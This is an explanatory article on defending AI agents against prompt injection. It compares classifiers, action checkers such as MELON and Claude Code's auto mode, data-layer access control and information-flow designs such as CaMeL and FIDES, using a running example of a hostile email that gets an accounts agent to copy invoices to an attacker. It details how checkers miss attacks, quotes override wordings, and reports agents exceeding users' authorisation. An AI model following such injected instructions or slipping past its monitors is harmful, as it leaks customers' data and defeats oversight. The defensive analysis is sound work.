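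Running a large model over every email is slow and expensive. Small classifiers are an older, cheaper alternative. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) described one, now called PIGuard, which they built because existing detectors had learned to react to single words such as "ignore" and "cancel". Those detectors could flag an ordinary accounts email such as "please ignore my last email and cancel invoice 1182".

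To measure the problem, Li and Liu assembled 339 harmless texts that each contained one to three such words. Meta's PromptGuard flagged 99% of them as attacks, and the best open-source detector at the time flagged 43%. Li and Liu then checked their own detector for the same fault by feeding it each token in its vocabulary separately and noting which ones it flagged. They generated 1,000 harmless samples from those tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch.

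The retrained detector caught 77% of attacks, but it also flagged 13% of the 339 harmless texts and 14% of ordinary harmless text. GPT-4o caught 79% of attacks on the same test but took nearly eight seconds per text, compared with 15 milliseconds for the small detector. These figures are from October 2024, and much stronger models now exist. Still, a classifier with this error rate would flag about one harmless email in seven, so few companies would let it delete customers' emails unsupervised.

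Error rates also depend heavily on the test. As a screen, GPT-4o missed 21% of attacks in Li and Liu's test and 0.23% in the PromptArmor test. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it on AgentDojo with a different prompt and estimated that it missed at least 21%. Different attacks could explain the gap between Li and Liu's result and PromptArmor's. But PromptArmor and MELON used the same benchmark and mostly the same attack wordings, so the prompt probably explains much of the gap between their results.

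Most of these wordings are also blatant. They include a command to ignore previous instructions, or a heading that marks the attacker's demand as important. The bookkeeping notice in attack A has neither. A good screen might still detect that a stranger's email contains an instruction about where to send invoices. But a customer who asks for their invoices to go to a new accountant is giving the same kind of instruction, and a screen can't determine from the wording any better than the agent can who has the authority to give it.

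### Comparing each action with the request

A checker can instead look at what the agent is about to do. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, December 2024) is an early example. Its checker tests only whether an instruction helps with something the user asked for, not whether it is harmful.

A model first extracts the user's goals from their request. It then extracts every instruction from each later message, including tool results and the agent's proposed tool calls. It scores how much each instruction contributes to each goal, from 0 to 1, and adds up the instruction's scores. If the total is zero, the system treats the instruction as misaligned. It blocks a misaligned tool call, tells the agent why, and reminds it of the user's goals so that the agent can try again.

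Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o as both agent and checker on AgentDojo. Against the strongest of three attack wordings, the checker cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 2.1%. With no attack, the agent completed 73.2% of tasks with the checker and 69.1% without it. The difference is four tasks out of 97, with one trial each, so it could be chance. Jia and colleagues don't report how often the checker wrongly blocked something, but the completion rate suggests it didn't happen often enough to do much damage. The banking agent, the closest of the four to an accounts department, did worst, with 6.3% of attacks still succeeding.

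The check depends on the user making a fairly specific request. Jia and colleagues discuss a user who tells an agent to complete everything on a to-do list. The list comes from a tool, but each item on it legitimately becomes part of the task. Similarly, if a clerk tells the accounts agent to deal with the morning's emails, almost any request in an email contributes to the user's goal. In attack A, too, the clerk asked the agent to send invoices, so a call that sends one more copy may well score above zero.

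### Running the task again without the request

Zhu and colleagues look for a change in what determines the agent's next step. Normally the step depends on what the user asked, but once an injection has taken over, it depends almost entirely on the text the agent has just read, and would be much the same whatever the user had asked.

MELON checks for an attack by running the model twice at each step. The original run has the full context. The masked run keeps the tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral instruction to summarise them and carry out any instructions they contain. If the two runs produce nearly the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user, so MELON stops the agent.

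Suppose the clerk asks which of the morning's emails dispute an invoice, and one email contains an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. In the original run the agent looks up disputed invoices, which it has no reason to do in the masked run. If it then proposes to send the customer list, it will probably have proposed the same thing in the masked run, and the match triggers the alarm.

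Three refinements make this work better. MELON keeps every tool call from the masked run, because a hijacked agent may finish part of the user's task before it starts the attacker's. It compares only the tool calls, not the text around them. It also matches calls by meaning instead of exact wording, and for an email it checks the recipient but not the contents.

With GPT-4o as the agent, MELON cut the average attack success rate across four attack wordings from 16.1% to 0.24%. For the most effective wording, the rate fell from 51.0% to 0.95%. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, and when there was no attack, the agent completed 68.0% of tasks with it, compared with 80.4% without it.

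It raised false alarms on nine of the 97 clean tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that in all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source without checking them. They argue that these are real security risks, not errors. That is fair for a to-do list on a public web page. But a clerk who has the agent answer customers' requests for duplicate invoices also has it follow outside instructions, for good reasons, and an accounts department would regard those alarms as mistakes.

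Zhu and colleagues also studied 66 attacks that got past MELON. In 73% of them, the attacker's goal needed no tool call because the agent's reply caused the harm, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. An email that made the accounts agent report a false total to the clerk would get through too. MELON might also miss attack A, because the notice asks for a copy of each outgoing invoice and the masked run has no invoices to send, so it may never produce a matching call.

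The three AgentDojo tests used similar attacks but counted things differently.

| Method | Attack success, without and with it | Tasks completed under attack, without and with it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, with GPT-4.1 as agent and checker | 54.5%, 0.0% | 64.3%, 72.0% | 0.56% of clean tool results |
| Task Shield, with GPT-4o | 47.7%, 2.1% | 50.1%, 69.8% | Not reported |
| MELON, with GPT-4o | 51.0%, 0.95% | 54.1%, 32.9% | 9.3% of clean tasks |

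The PromptArmor row combines results for four attack wordings, while the other rows report results for the most effective one. MELON's completion rate is low partly because it ends the whole task when it detects an attack, while PromptArmor deletes the suspicious text and Task Shield lets the agent try again.

The false-alarm figures are even harder to compare. PromptArmor's rate is the share of clean tool results wrongly flagged, while MELON's is the share of clean tasks, each of which may involve several tool results. Both research groups also tested an older classifier built on DeBERTa, a small model. It wrongly flagged 28% of clean tool results in the PromptArmor study and 62% of clean tasks in the MELON study. A single false alarm can cause a whole task to be counted as flagged, so counting by task gives a higher rate for much the same behaviour.

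### Ten attacks in 10,000 messages

Because attacks are rare, most of a checker's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose the accounts department receives 10,000 messages, 10 of which are attacks. A checker that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would catch 9 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms.

- It flags 9 of the 10 attacks.
- It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless messages, which is about 100.
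- Of the 109 or so messages it flags, only 9 (about 8%) are attacks.
- One attack gets through without a flag.

Someone who reviews these alerts will read about eleven harmless messages for every attack. If they stop reading the alerts, as people do when they get too many approval requests, the nine attacks that the checker caught may also get through.

If the published false-alarm rates carried over to this inbox, PromptArmor would wrongly flag about 7 harmless messages with GPT-4o and about 56 with GPT-4.1, while PIGuard would wrongly flag more than 1,400. The problem is far worse on the public web, where Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about eight injections per million pages. At that rate, a checker with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every seven attacks it caught.

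The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. If it discards the message, the company loses a customer's email. If it deletes one sentence, the agent can usually still do its work, although that sentence may have been the customer's actual request. If it blocks one action and lets the agent try another, the only harm may be a delay of a few seconds. Developers can use a stricter checker if they limit the harm from false alarms.

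### Two checkers that miss the same attack

One way to reduce errors is to have several checkers vote. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages. If their errors are independent, a majority vote misses only 2.8% of attacks and wrongly flags about 0.03% of harmless messages. A stricter system that acts whenever any of the three raises an alarm would miss 0.1% of attacks but wrongly flag about 3% of harmless messages.

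These figures rely on independence. For two checkers with miss rates p1 and p2, the chance that both miss the same attack is

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one checker's misses provide no information about the other's. If both checkers miss 10% of attacks, the first term is 1%, and the square root comes to 9%. With independent errors the pair therefore misses 1% of attacks. At ρ = 0.5 it misses 5.5%, and at ρ = 1 it misses 10%, so the second checker contributes nothing.

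In the middle case, the second checker misses 55% of the attacks that the first one misses. Paying for a second checker therefore cuts the company's misses by 45%, compared with 90% if the two checkers' errors were independent.

MELON's theoretical guarantee depends on the same assumption. Zhu and colleagues propose replacing the single masked run with many, each with a different neutral instruction, and averaging how closely their tool calls match the original run's. They then use a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to limit the chance of an error. For harmless actions the bound is exp(−2n(θ−μ)²), where n is the number of masked runs, θ is the threshold for an alarm and μ is the average similarity score for harmless actions. With 100 runs, a threshold of 0.5 and an average of 0.3, this comes to about 0.03%. (The paper prints a slightly lower figure, which does not follow from its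 formula.)

The inequality holds only if the runs err independently. In MELON, one model reads the same hostile text a hundred times, with a different opening instruction each time, so an email that gets past the first run has a good chance of getting past the others. When Zhu and colleagues tried five neutral instructions one at a time, between 0.95% and 1.43% of attacks succeeded under each. The value of a vote would depend on whether the same attacks got through every time, which those totals don't show.

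Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. It found that errors were correlated, and substantially more so among models that were individually accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. A company that picks the two best-scoring checkers may therefore get a pair that tends to miss the same attacks.

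That study did not test injection detectors, and its measure can't directly replace ρ in the formula. A checker has only two possible answers, so two checkers that miss the same attack always agree. How often both miss the same attack is more useful to know than either checker's own miss rate. An operator can measure this by running both checkers on the same set of attacks and counting the joint misses.

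Checkers may be less likely to make the same mistakes if they see different information than if they come from different companies. In the PromptArmor test, the agent and the screen were the same model with different tasks and prompts, and the screen still caught nearly everything that would have misled the agent. A checker that sees only the proposed action shares even less information with the agent, because it never reads the email that a screen has to judge.

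### Checkers that do not read the email

A checker that reads hostile text can itself be injected. An email can contain text aimed at both the screening model and the agent, and if it works on both, the second model doesn't stop the attack. PromptArmor and Task Shield are both vulnerable because their checkers read tool results. Companies that build browser and coding agents have responded by keeping the hostile text from at least one checker.

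*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate Gemini model that reviews each action the browser's agent proposes. This model receives information about the action but no unfiltered web content, and it checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If it rejects an action, the agent gets feedback and makes another plan. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user. Google based the design partly on research on separating the model that reads from the model that acts.

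Chrome also runs a classifier on every page the agent sees, and asks the user to confirm purchases, payments and messages. Parker gives no error rates for any of this, though Google continuously tests the system with attacks it generates automatically.

Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a model handles most approvals instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this checker receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results because they can contain hostile text. It also removes the agent's own explanations, since a hijacked agent could write a persuasive case for a bad action. If a file contains an instruction to upload a password to a website and the agent follows it, the checker receives the upload call without the file's text. The user did not ask for the upload, which is usually enough for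 the checker to block it.

Anthropic also tried showing the checker everything, which made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Showing it only the tool calls led to the fewest misses, but the checker then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The restricted view reduces exposure without removing it. Three routes remain, and the first two are inferences from the design:

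- A tool call can carry the attacker's words, for example in the body of an email that the agent proposes to send.
- If a clerk pastes in a supplier's letter, the checker receives it as part of the user's message.
- When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's checker treats the first agent's instructions as the user's. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the agent delegates it, and checks the second agent's actions again before passing on its results.

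The checker also loses information it might need. Anthropic concedes that if the agent acts on an item the user never named, the checker can't tell whether the agent found it in a query or made it up.

That gap matters in attack A. The clerk asks the agent to send out the day's invoices without naming any addresses, because the agent can look them up in the database. The checker doesn't see the database's results, so it sees only invoices going to addresses the clerk never mentioned, both the customers' and the attacker's. It might notice that every invoice goes out twice and that one address keeps recurring, but a single invoice would give it much less evidence. Letting the checker consult the customer database would solve this, but then the ordinary rule on recipients could check the addresses without a model.

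The best time to catch attack B is when the agent saves the forwarding instruction, since the clerk never asked it to remember anything. Three weeks later, the checker's decision depends on how the software presents the saved preference. If the checker receives the preference as something the user said, the extra copy looks authorised. If the checker doesn't receive the preference, it may also block copies that staff did ask for.

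### Error rates in coding agents

Anthropic has published error rates for the two-stage checker in auto mode. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. The model looks at the action again, and reasons before deciding, only if the filter flags it. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped the user's wishes with no attacker involved, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

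| | Harmless calls blocked | Oversteps missed | Data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague request, or approval of a similar earlier action, as the user's permission. Instructions from clerks such as "sort out the inbox" would often be vague enough to cause this mistake.

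None of the three sets measures injection directly. The data thefts come closest to attack A, though they involve methods such as uploads to websites, not email. Anthropic also runs a separate model that scans tool results for injections and adds a warning to the agent's context, but gives no error rate for it.

An independent stress test had much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment that used 128 scenarios to test ambiguous requests instead of injections. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 20% of the legitimate ones. Many of the dangerous actions never reached the checker, because auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without review. Even among the kinds of actions it does review, the checker missed 70% of the dangerous ones. Real users' requests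 are probably clearer on average, so these figures better reflect hard cases than everyday use.

The checker replaces human approval, which has its own error rate. Claude Code users accept 93% of the permission requests they see. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison points out that auto mode would have allowed the other 11%. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. This is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, but the study comes from Anthropic, which sells the product.

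OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex. OpenAI reports that, in the company's own use, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to go beyond the sandbox. Some of its refusals may have been right, so the remaining 0.9% were not necessarily all false alarms. OpenAI also reports that the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped. For artificial prompt injections, Vaughan (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, puts the denial rate at 99.3%. All these tests used fixed sets of cases, but an attacker who knows the checker can keep rewording an email until it gets through.

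A reviewer also has to see an action to catch an attack. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that Codex's reviewer checks for private data going to untrusted destinations, but doesn't run when a tool call stays within what the user's policy already allows. An accounts agent needs permission to send email, and if its policy allows the mail tool in general, attack A would not trigger a review. To catch it, the company would have to send every outgoing invoice to the reviewer and accept the delay and the occasional wrongly blocked invoice.

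## What does access control at the data source prevent?

A checking model may approve a harmful query because the user's request was vague or because a hostile email misled the model. Access control at the data source is meant to block such queries even after they have been approved. The agent will eventually request records it shouldn't have, and the database must refuse those requests regardless of what the prompt contains.

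In September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance based on this assumption. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they warn that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". They advise companies to apply their existing access rules when an agent retrieves data, and to filter the results before the model reads them. For example, an agent working for a clerk shouldn't be able to open a record that the clerk can't.

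Refusing every tool call that no policy explicitly allows ranks even higher in the guidance. AWS's *Agentic security*, Rittenhouse's own summary, adds that the risk falls substantially if no single component combines all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta. AWS sells services that implement much of this advice.

### How a database limits a query

The simplest access rules depend on a person's job. Under role-based access control, accounts clerks might be allowed to read invoices, but only payroll staff could read salaries. Attribute-based access control can use any property of the person, the record or the circumstances, so a company could let clerks open only the records of customers assigned to them.

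Databases can apply such a rule to each row of a table. Suppose an agent working for a clerk requests every customer with an unpaid invoice. A row-level filter adds the condition that the customer must be assigned to that clerk, so the database returns only the clerk's own customers with unpaid invoices. A hostile email can change the agent's query but not the condition that the database adds.

This works only if the agent cannot alter the identity the database relies on. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives an example from August 2026. When an employee signs in, a login service issues a signed token containing their department. The agent passes the token to AWS's credential service, which checks the signature and returns temporary credentials for that department's part of the database. The agent's own account can't read the table at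 all. AWS contrasts this with the common practice of giving the agent access to everything and relying on its code to add the right filter, in which a single bug or successful injection can expose the full dataset.

The example separates Sales from Finance, which wouldn't help if every clerk belonged to Finance. The accounts agent would need a token that identifies the clerk or their group of customers, and AWS says the method works with other attributes.

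*Privacy Conductor* (2026) applies a similar idea to documents. An assistant can reach the document store only through a gate that checks the user's role and relationships against a policy. The gate never reads the text of the request, so persuasive wording has no effect on it.

A check in the agent's usual database tool would be weaker than one at the data source, because the agent may be able to reach the data another way. AWS warns that agents able to run shell commands can call its services directly, bypassing the tool servers that normally handle their requests.

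### From 40,000 customers to 200

Suppose the company has 40,000 customers, and its accounts agent uses a shared database account that can read all their records. If a hostile email makes the agent request the whole list, the database returns all 40,000 records, and the attacker can get as many as the agent can send out.

If the agent instead has the permissions of a clerk who handles 200 customers, the injection in the email still works and the model makes the same request, but the database returns only 200 records. The permission check reduces the number of records at risk by 99.5%.

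That limit applies to each session, so if the email misleads the agent while it works for ten clerks with separate lists of 200 customers, it can expose 2,000 records. Attack B could do this with a single email if all the clerks share one agent memory. The limit also doesn't protect any records when the agent works for a manager who can open all of them, unless the company gives the manager's agent fewer permissions than the manager has.

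### Keeping forbidden documents out of search results

Many agents also search contracts, old emails and other documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds passages relevant to a request and adds them to the model's context. It often finds them by converting each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looking for vectors close to the request's vector.

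A passage can be highly relevant to a clerk's question and still be one that the clerk may not read. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, therefore require a document d to meet two conditions before it reaches the model for user u and query q:

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

Here θ is the minimum relevance score and P is the access policy. Ordinary search checks only relevance. Arceo and Narsing tested their own design for a system that several organisations or departments share. Without the permission condition, 98–100% of test queries returned another group's data, and attribute-based rules eliminated these leaks. The design's guarantee holds only if logins and ownership labels are correct and the database applies its filters correctly.

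A company can apply the permission condition at different points:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate index for each department | The agent has no permission to open the others | Documents that departments share need copies |
| Filter during the search | The search considers only permitted documents | A wrong label gives a wrong result |
| Filter after the search | Software removes forbidden documents from the results | Few or no results may remain |

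Sources differ on whether filtering after the search is secure. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG defences, cites one in which filtering after the search exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing consider it secure if the filter runs before the text reaches the model, although it may miss relevant documents in a large collection. Both could be right if the cited study counted text as exposed when it had left the store but not yet reached the model.

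Filters in application code can also have bugs. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) simulated such bugs over 1,000 queries and found leaks in two of them, and none when the database filtered the rows. That difference could be chance. A better reason to filter in the database is that one rule then covers every program that queries it.

Some designs use a model to infer what a person's role allows. Liu and colleagues report that one of these, *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025), reached 85% accuracy on 389 queries and did slightly worse overall than a simple fixed filter.

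Fixed filters need accurate labels. In a test by Liu and colleagues, 12.5% of the access labels were missing and the system treated unlabelled documents as open to everyone. Models then copied restricted text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. Treating unlabelled documents as closed would prevent this but would hide some documents from people entitled to read them.

Nearly all of the 26 access-control studies in the survey report an improvement, but most of the research doesn't test anything like attack A. Across all 118 studies, only 16 consider a user who is authorised to read the data, and only 11 let the attacker adapt over several queries. Researchers almost always tested their own defences. No controlled study appears to have measured how much permission checks reduce theft through prompt injection in companies that use agents.

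### Redaction, logs and backups

Redaction removes sensitive details, such as bank account numbers, from text. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend filtering personal information out of the agent's output. Removing the details before the model reads them, as *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes, is safer because the model can't leak details it hasn't read. An agent that answers questions about invoices rarely needs customers' bank details, so the company can deny the agent's database account access to them.

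Output filters are easier to evade because a model can reword what it has read. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that deleted any run of about eight words that matched a protected document. The filter eliminated long verbatim copying, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. The attacker had recovered only 3.3% after the first question, so a one-question test would have made the filter look very effective.

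An operation-level log records each access to data, not just the conversation with the user. *AGL-1* (2026) recommends recording the query, the identity of the user or agent, the documents and their versions, and the decision to allow or refuse access, with a reason. Rittenhouse and Johnson would also keep every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter. With this log, the company could work out which customers to warn after attack A. But it probably wouldn't notice the attack from the log's access entries, because they would show a clerk's agent opening the records of that clerk's own customers.

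Logs can also leak data. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) describes 55 attacks on the database credentials and shared logs of a system designed to keep departments' data separate. The defences succeeded against 92% of the attacks, but badly configured credentials and logging remained a risk. If a log contains customer records that an agent has read, it needs access rules as strict as the database's.

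Backups help a company recover if an agent deletes or corrupts data, as long as the agent's credentials don't give it access to them. TrustedSec's *protecting backups* recommends guarding against deletion both through the backup software and directly in the underlying storage. The most effective protection is storage that prevents any changes for a set period. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* describes a commercial version in which even the account administrator cannot alter a backup. Backups don't help once an attacker has stolen a copy of the data.

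### Who authorised access to a record?

Kiteworks, which sells data-governance software, argues that sandboxes leave a gap in the audit trail. It says the OpenShell sandbox can control what an agent does as a program, but cannot show which record the agent opened or which person authorised it. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in this argument, but its description of the gap is largely right. A network log can show that the agent connected to the invoice database, but not which customers it looked up or for which clerk.

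The legal argument is weaker. Kiteworks cites section 164.312(b) of HIPAA, the US health-privacy rules. The section, as the US health department issued it in 2003, requires organisations to record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic health information. A network log alone would probably not be detailed enough, but the section does not mention a human authoriser for each access. Kiteworks' summary of PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, also mentions logging all access but no requirement for a named authoriser. Kiteworks nevertheless says that compliance assessors in general demand a chain from each agent action to a person, though of the four sets of rules it covers, it ties that demand only to CMMC, a US security scheme for defence contractors.

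Kiteworks' *Enforce AI Agent Access Control at the Data Layer* also cites the SANS and AWS guidance to support its case. The guidance favours checks at retrieval, but a company may already have the tools for them. If the database logs each query under the clerk's identity, it produces much of the evidence that Kiteworks describes. With a shared account, the log would show only the agent's identity.

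### Old permissions and outdated copies

Access control enforces whatever permissions the company has set, including mistaken ones. A clerk who covered for a colleague two years ago may still have access to that colleague's customer records. The clerk may never have opened them, but a hijacked agent with the clerk's permissions can request them all in seconds. A company should therefore review its permissions before connecting an agent.

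A search index can have outdated permissions because it stores copies of them. AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* describes a service that copies each document's lists of allowed and denied users into its index and filters search results accordingly. If a document's owner withdraws someone's access, the index may still have the old list. Unblocked, a software company, points out that searches can then keep leaking the document until the service next reads the source. Checking current permissions at each query avoids that delay.

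The vectors of deleted documents can also remain in an index. In research cited by Liu and colleagues, attackers could partly reconstruct the deleted text from these vectors until someone rebuilt the index. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a vector can reveal the approximate content of a passage even if the index doesn't store the text. Access rules on the original documents don't protect the vectors, which need their own rules.

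With some search services, the agent's code must apply the access filter. In the AWS example, the code filters each document search by the user's department, and AWS says its permission system can't enforce that filter. A model that supplies only the search terms can't remove the filter, but an attacker who runs code inside the agent's process might be able to. For stricter isolation, AWS suggests a separate document collection for each department.

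### Attack A needs only permitted records

Correct permissions and up-to-date indexes limit attack A to the clerk's own 200 customers, but they don't stop it. The agent requests only those customers' invoices, and the database correctly returns them. The agent then sends copies to the attacker without failing any permission check, because the database controls who may read a record but not where the agent sends it afterwards.

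*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a database agent whose model writes a program to process the data but never reads the data itself. Hostile text in a delivery note therefore can't influence the model, but information can still leak through the program's output.

However, permissions can help enforce the rule that invoices may go only to the customer's address in the database, if the agent's account has read-only access to customer details. Other leaks of permitted data are harder to stop because the software has to track where the data came from after it leaves the database, for example by labeling it.

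## Can labels on data stop untrusted text from causing actions?

Information-flow control labels data and restricts what data with each label may influence and where it may go, even after it leaves the database. Ordinary software tracks the labels as the agent works and checks them before each action, so the defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack from its wording.

The approach assumes that software can label every source correctly when its content arrives. If the mail tool marks a stranger's email as untrusted, that label limits what the email can cause, however persuasive the text is. Every later check relies on the same label, so if the tool wrongly marks the email as trusted, those checks will treat it as trusted too.

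### Integrity, confidentiality and Biba's principle

An integrity label records whether an attacker could have written the data. In the simplest version, data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The clerk's request is trusted, while the body of an incoming email is untrusted. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, often as a list of people.

When software derives a value z from two others, x and y, z takes the most restrictive combination of their labels, known as the join:

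label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who may read both inputs may read the result. If the accounts agent puts the invoices of two customers, Patel and Jones, into one table, the permitted readers are {staff, Patel} ∩ {staff, Jones} = {staff}, and the agent can't send the table to either customer.

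Language models complicate this rule because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a given output. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) therefore assume that every part did, and give each output the join of the labels on everything in the context.

Confidentiality labels also prevent accidental leaks. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't supposed to see those figures. Once the agent has read both, only Alex may read its output, so the software stops it from replying to Marco on its own.

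The integrity rule comes from a security model that Kenneth Biba described in 1977 to protect data from improper changes. Narisetty and colleagues apply it to agents in two steps. When an agent reads low-integrity data, the software lowers the agent to that level, and then bars it from authorising high-integrity actions, such as payments. Lowering the level stops the software from trusting a hijacked agent, but it would have no effect without the ban on those actions.

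### Attack A with labels

Suppose the company adds these labels to the accounts agent and changes nothing else. The clerk asks it to work through the inbox and send the day's invoices. The model reads the hostile bookkeeping notice, its context becomes untrusted, and the software blocks every email the model then tries to send. This stops Attack A, but the customers don't get their invoices.

A usable design must keep the notice away from the model that chooses the tool calls and label each part of a call separately. Costa and colleagues give a suitable rule for a messaging tool. The decision to send and the recipient must both be trusted, but the message may contain untrusted text.

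| Proposed email | Source of the recipient's address | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice to its customer | The customer database (trusted) | Allowed |
| A copy of that invoice to the attacker | The bookkeeping notice (untrusted) | Refused |
| A summary of the notice to the clerk's manager | The clerk's request (trusted) | Allowed |

This rule is more flexible than one that allows invoices only to the customer's address in the database. If a clerk types in the address of a customer's auditor, the address is trusted and the invoice can be sent there.

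A company can also require every recipient to be on the invoice's list of permitted readers. That check would stop attack A even if the mail tool wrongly labelled the notice as trusted, because the attacker isn't on the list. It would also stop the clerk from writing to the auditor until somebody added the auditor to the list.

### The dual-LLM pattern

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed separating the model that reads untrusted text from the model that can act. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes the resulting dual-LLM pattern, which has two models and a piece of conventional software called the orchestrator. In the accounts agent, it would work like this:

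1. The privileged model receives the clerk's request. It can call tools but never reads untrusted text.
2. It asks for the morning's emails. The orchestrator fetches them, stores them, and returns only names such as $EMAIL1.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $EMAIL1. The orchestrator gives the text to the quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores its answer as $SUMMARY1.
4. The privileged model asks to send $SUMMARY1 to the clerk's manager. The orchestrator inserts the real text when it calls the mail tool.

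The bookkeeping notice can still distort the quarantined model's output, but that model can only produce text. It can't add a call to the mail tool, and the privileged model never receives the notice's instruction to do so.

Separating the models protects the choice of action but not the values that the action takes from an email. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to reply to whatever contact address a supplier gives in a letter. The quarantined model extracts the address, the orchestrator stores it as $ADDRESS1, and the privileged model sends the reply there without seeing the address. An attacker who controls the letter therefore also controls who receives the reply.

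### CaMeL writes a program first

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, closes that gap by tracking where each value came from. The privileged model turns the clerk's request into a short program before the agent reads anything untrusted. For the day's invoices, the program might look like this:

```
for invoice in database.invoices(date=today):
    address = database.address(invoice.customer)
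    mail.send(to=address, attachment=invoice)

emails = mail.read(date=today)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
show(summary)
```

A special interpreter runs the program line by line. It tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and passes the tag on to anything computed from that value. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a policy. Here the recipient comes from the customer database, so the policy allows the call. Only the quarantined model reads the notice, and nothing in the notice can add a line to the program.

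In the example of the supplier's letter, the program would be just as easy to write, but the tag on the address would show that it came from an outside document. The policy could then block the reply or have the clerk confirm the address.

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3 model and reported that it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues report that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, and that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The seven-point loss is probably a favourable case. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a reduction of up to 30% for designs of this type on the same benchmark.

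### FIDES decides what to hide as it goes

CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop instead, so the planning model can choose its next step after each result.

When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the current context. It shows the planning model any field that wouldn't make the context more restrictive and replaces the others with variable names. The model might therefore see an email's date but not its body. It can then do any of three things with a hidden value:

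- pass the variable to another tool without reading it
- have a quarantined model process it, which produces another hidden variable
- read it directly, which makes the context untrusted and rules out many later actions

The planning model can also learn a little from untrusted text without reading it, if the quarantined model is limited to a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. With a yes-or-no answer, an attacker who controls an email can determine at most one bit of what the planning model sees, which is too little to carry an instruction. A policy may accept such an answer from an untrusted email while rejecting free text from it.

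Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces. They removed cases that the benchmark misjudged before counting the successful attacks in the table's second column. The other columns give the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Workplace chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
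| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

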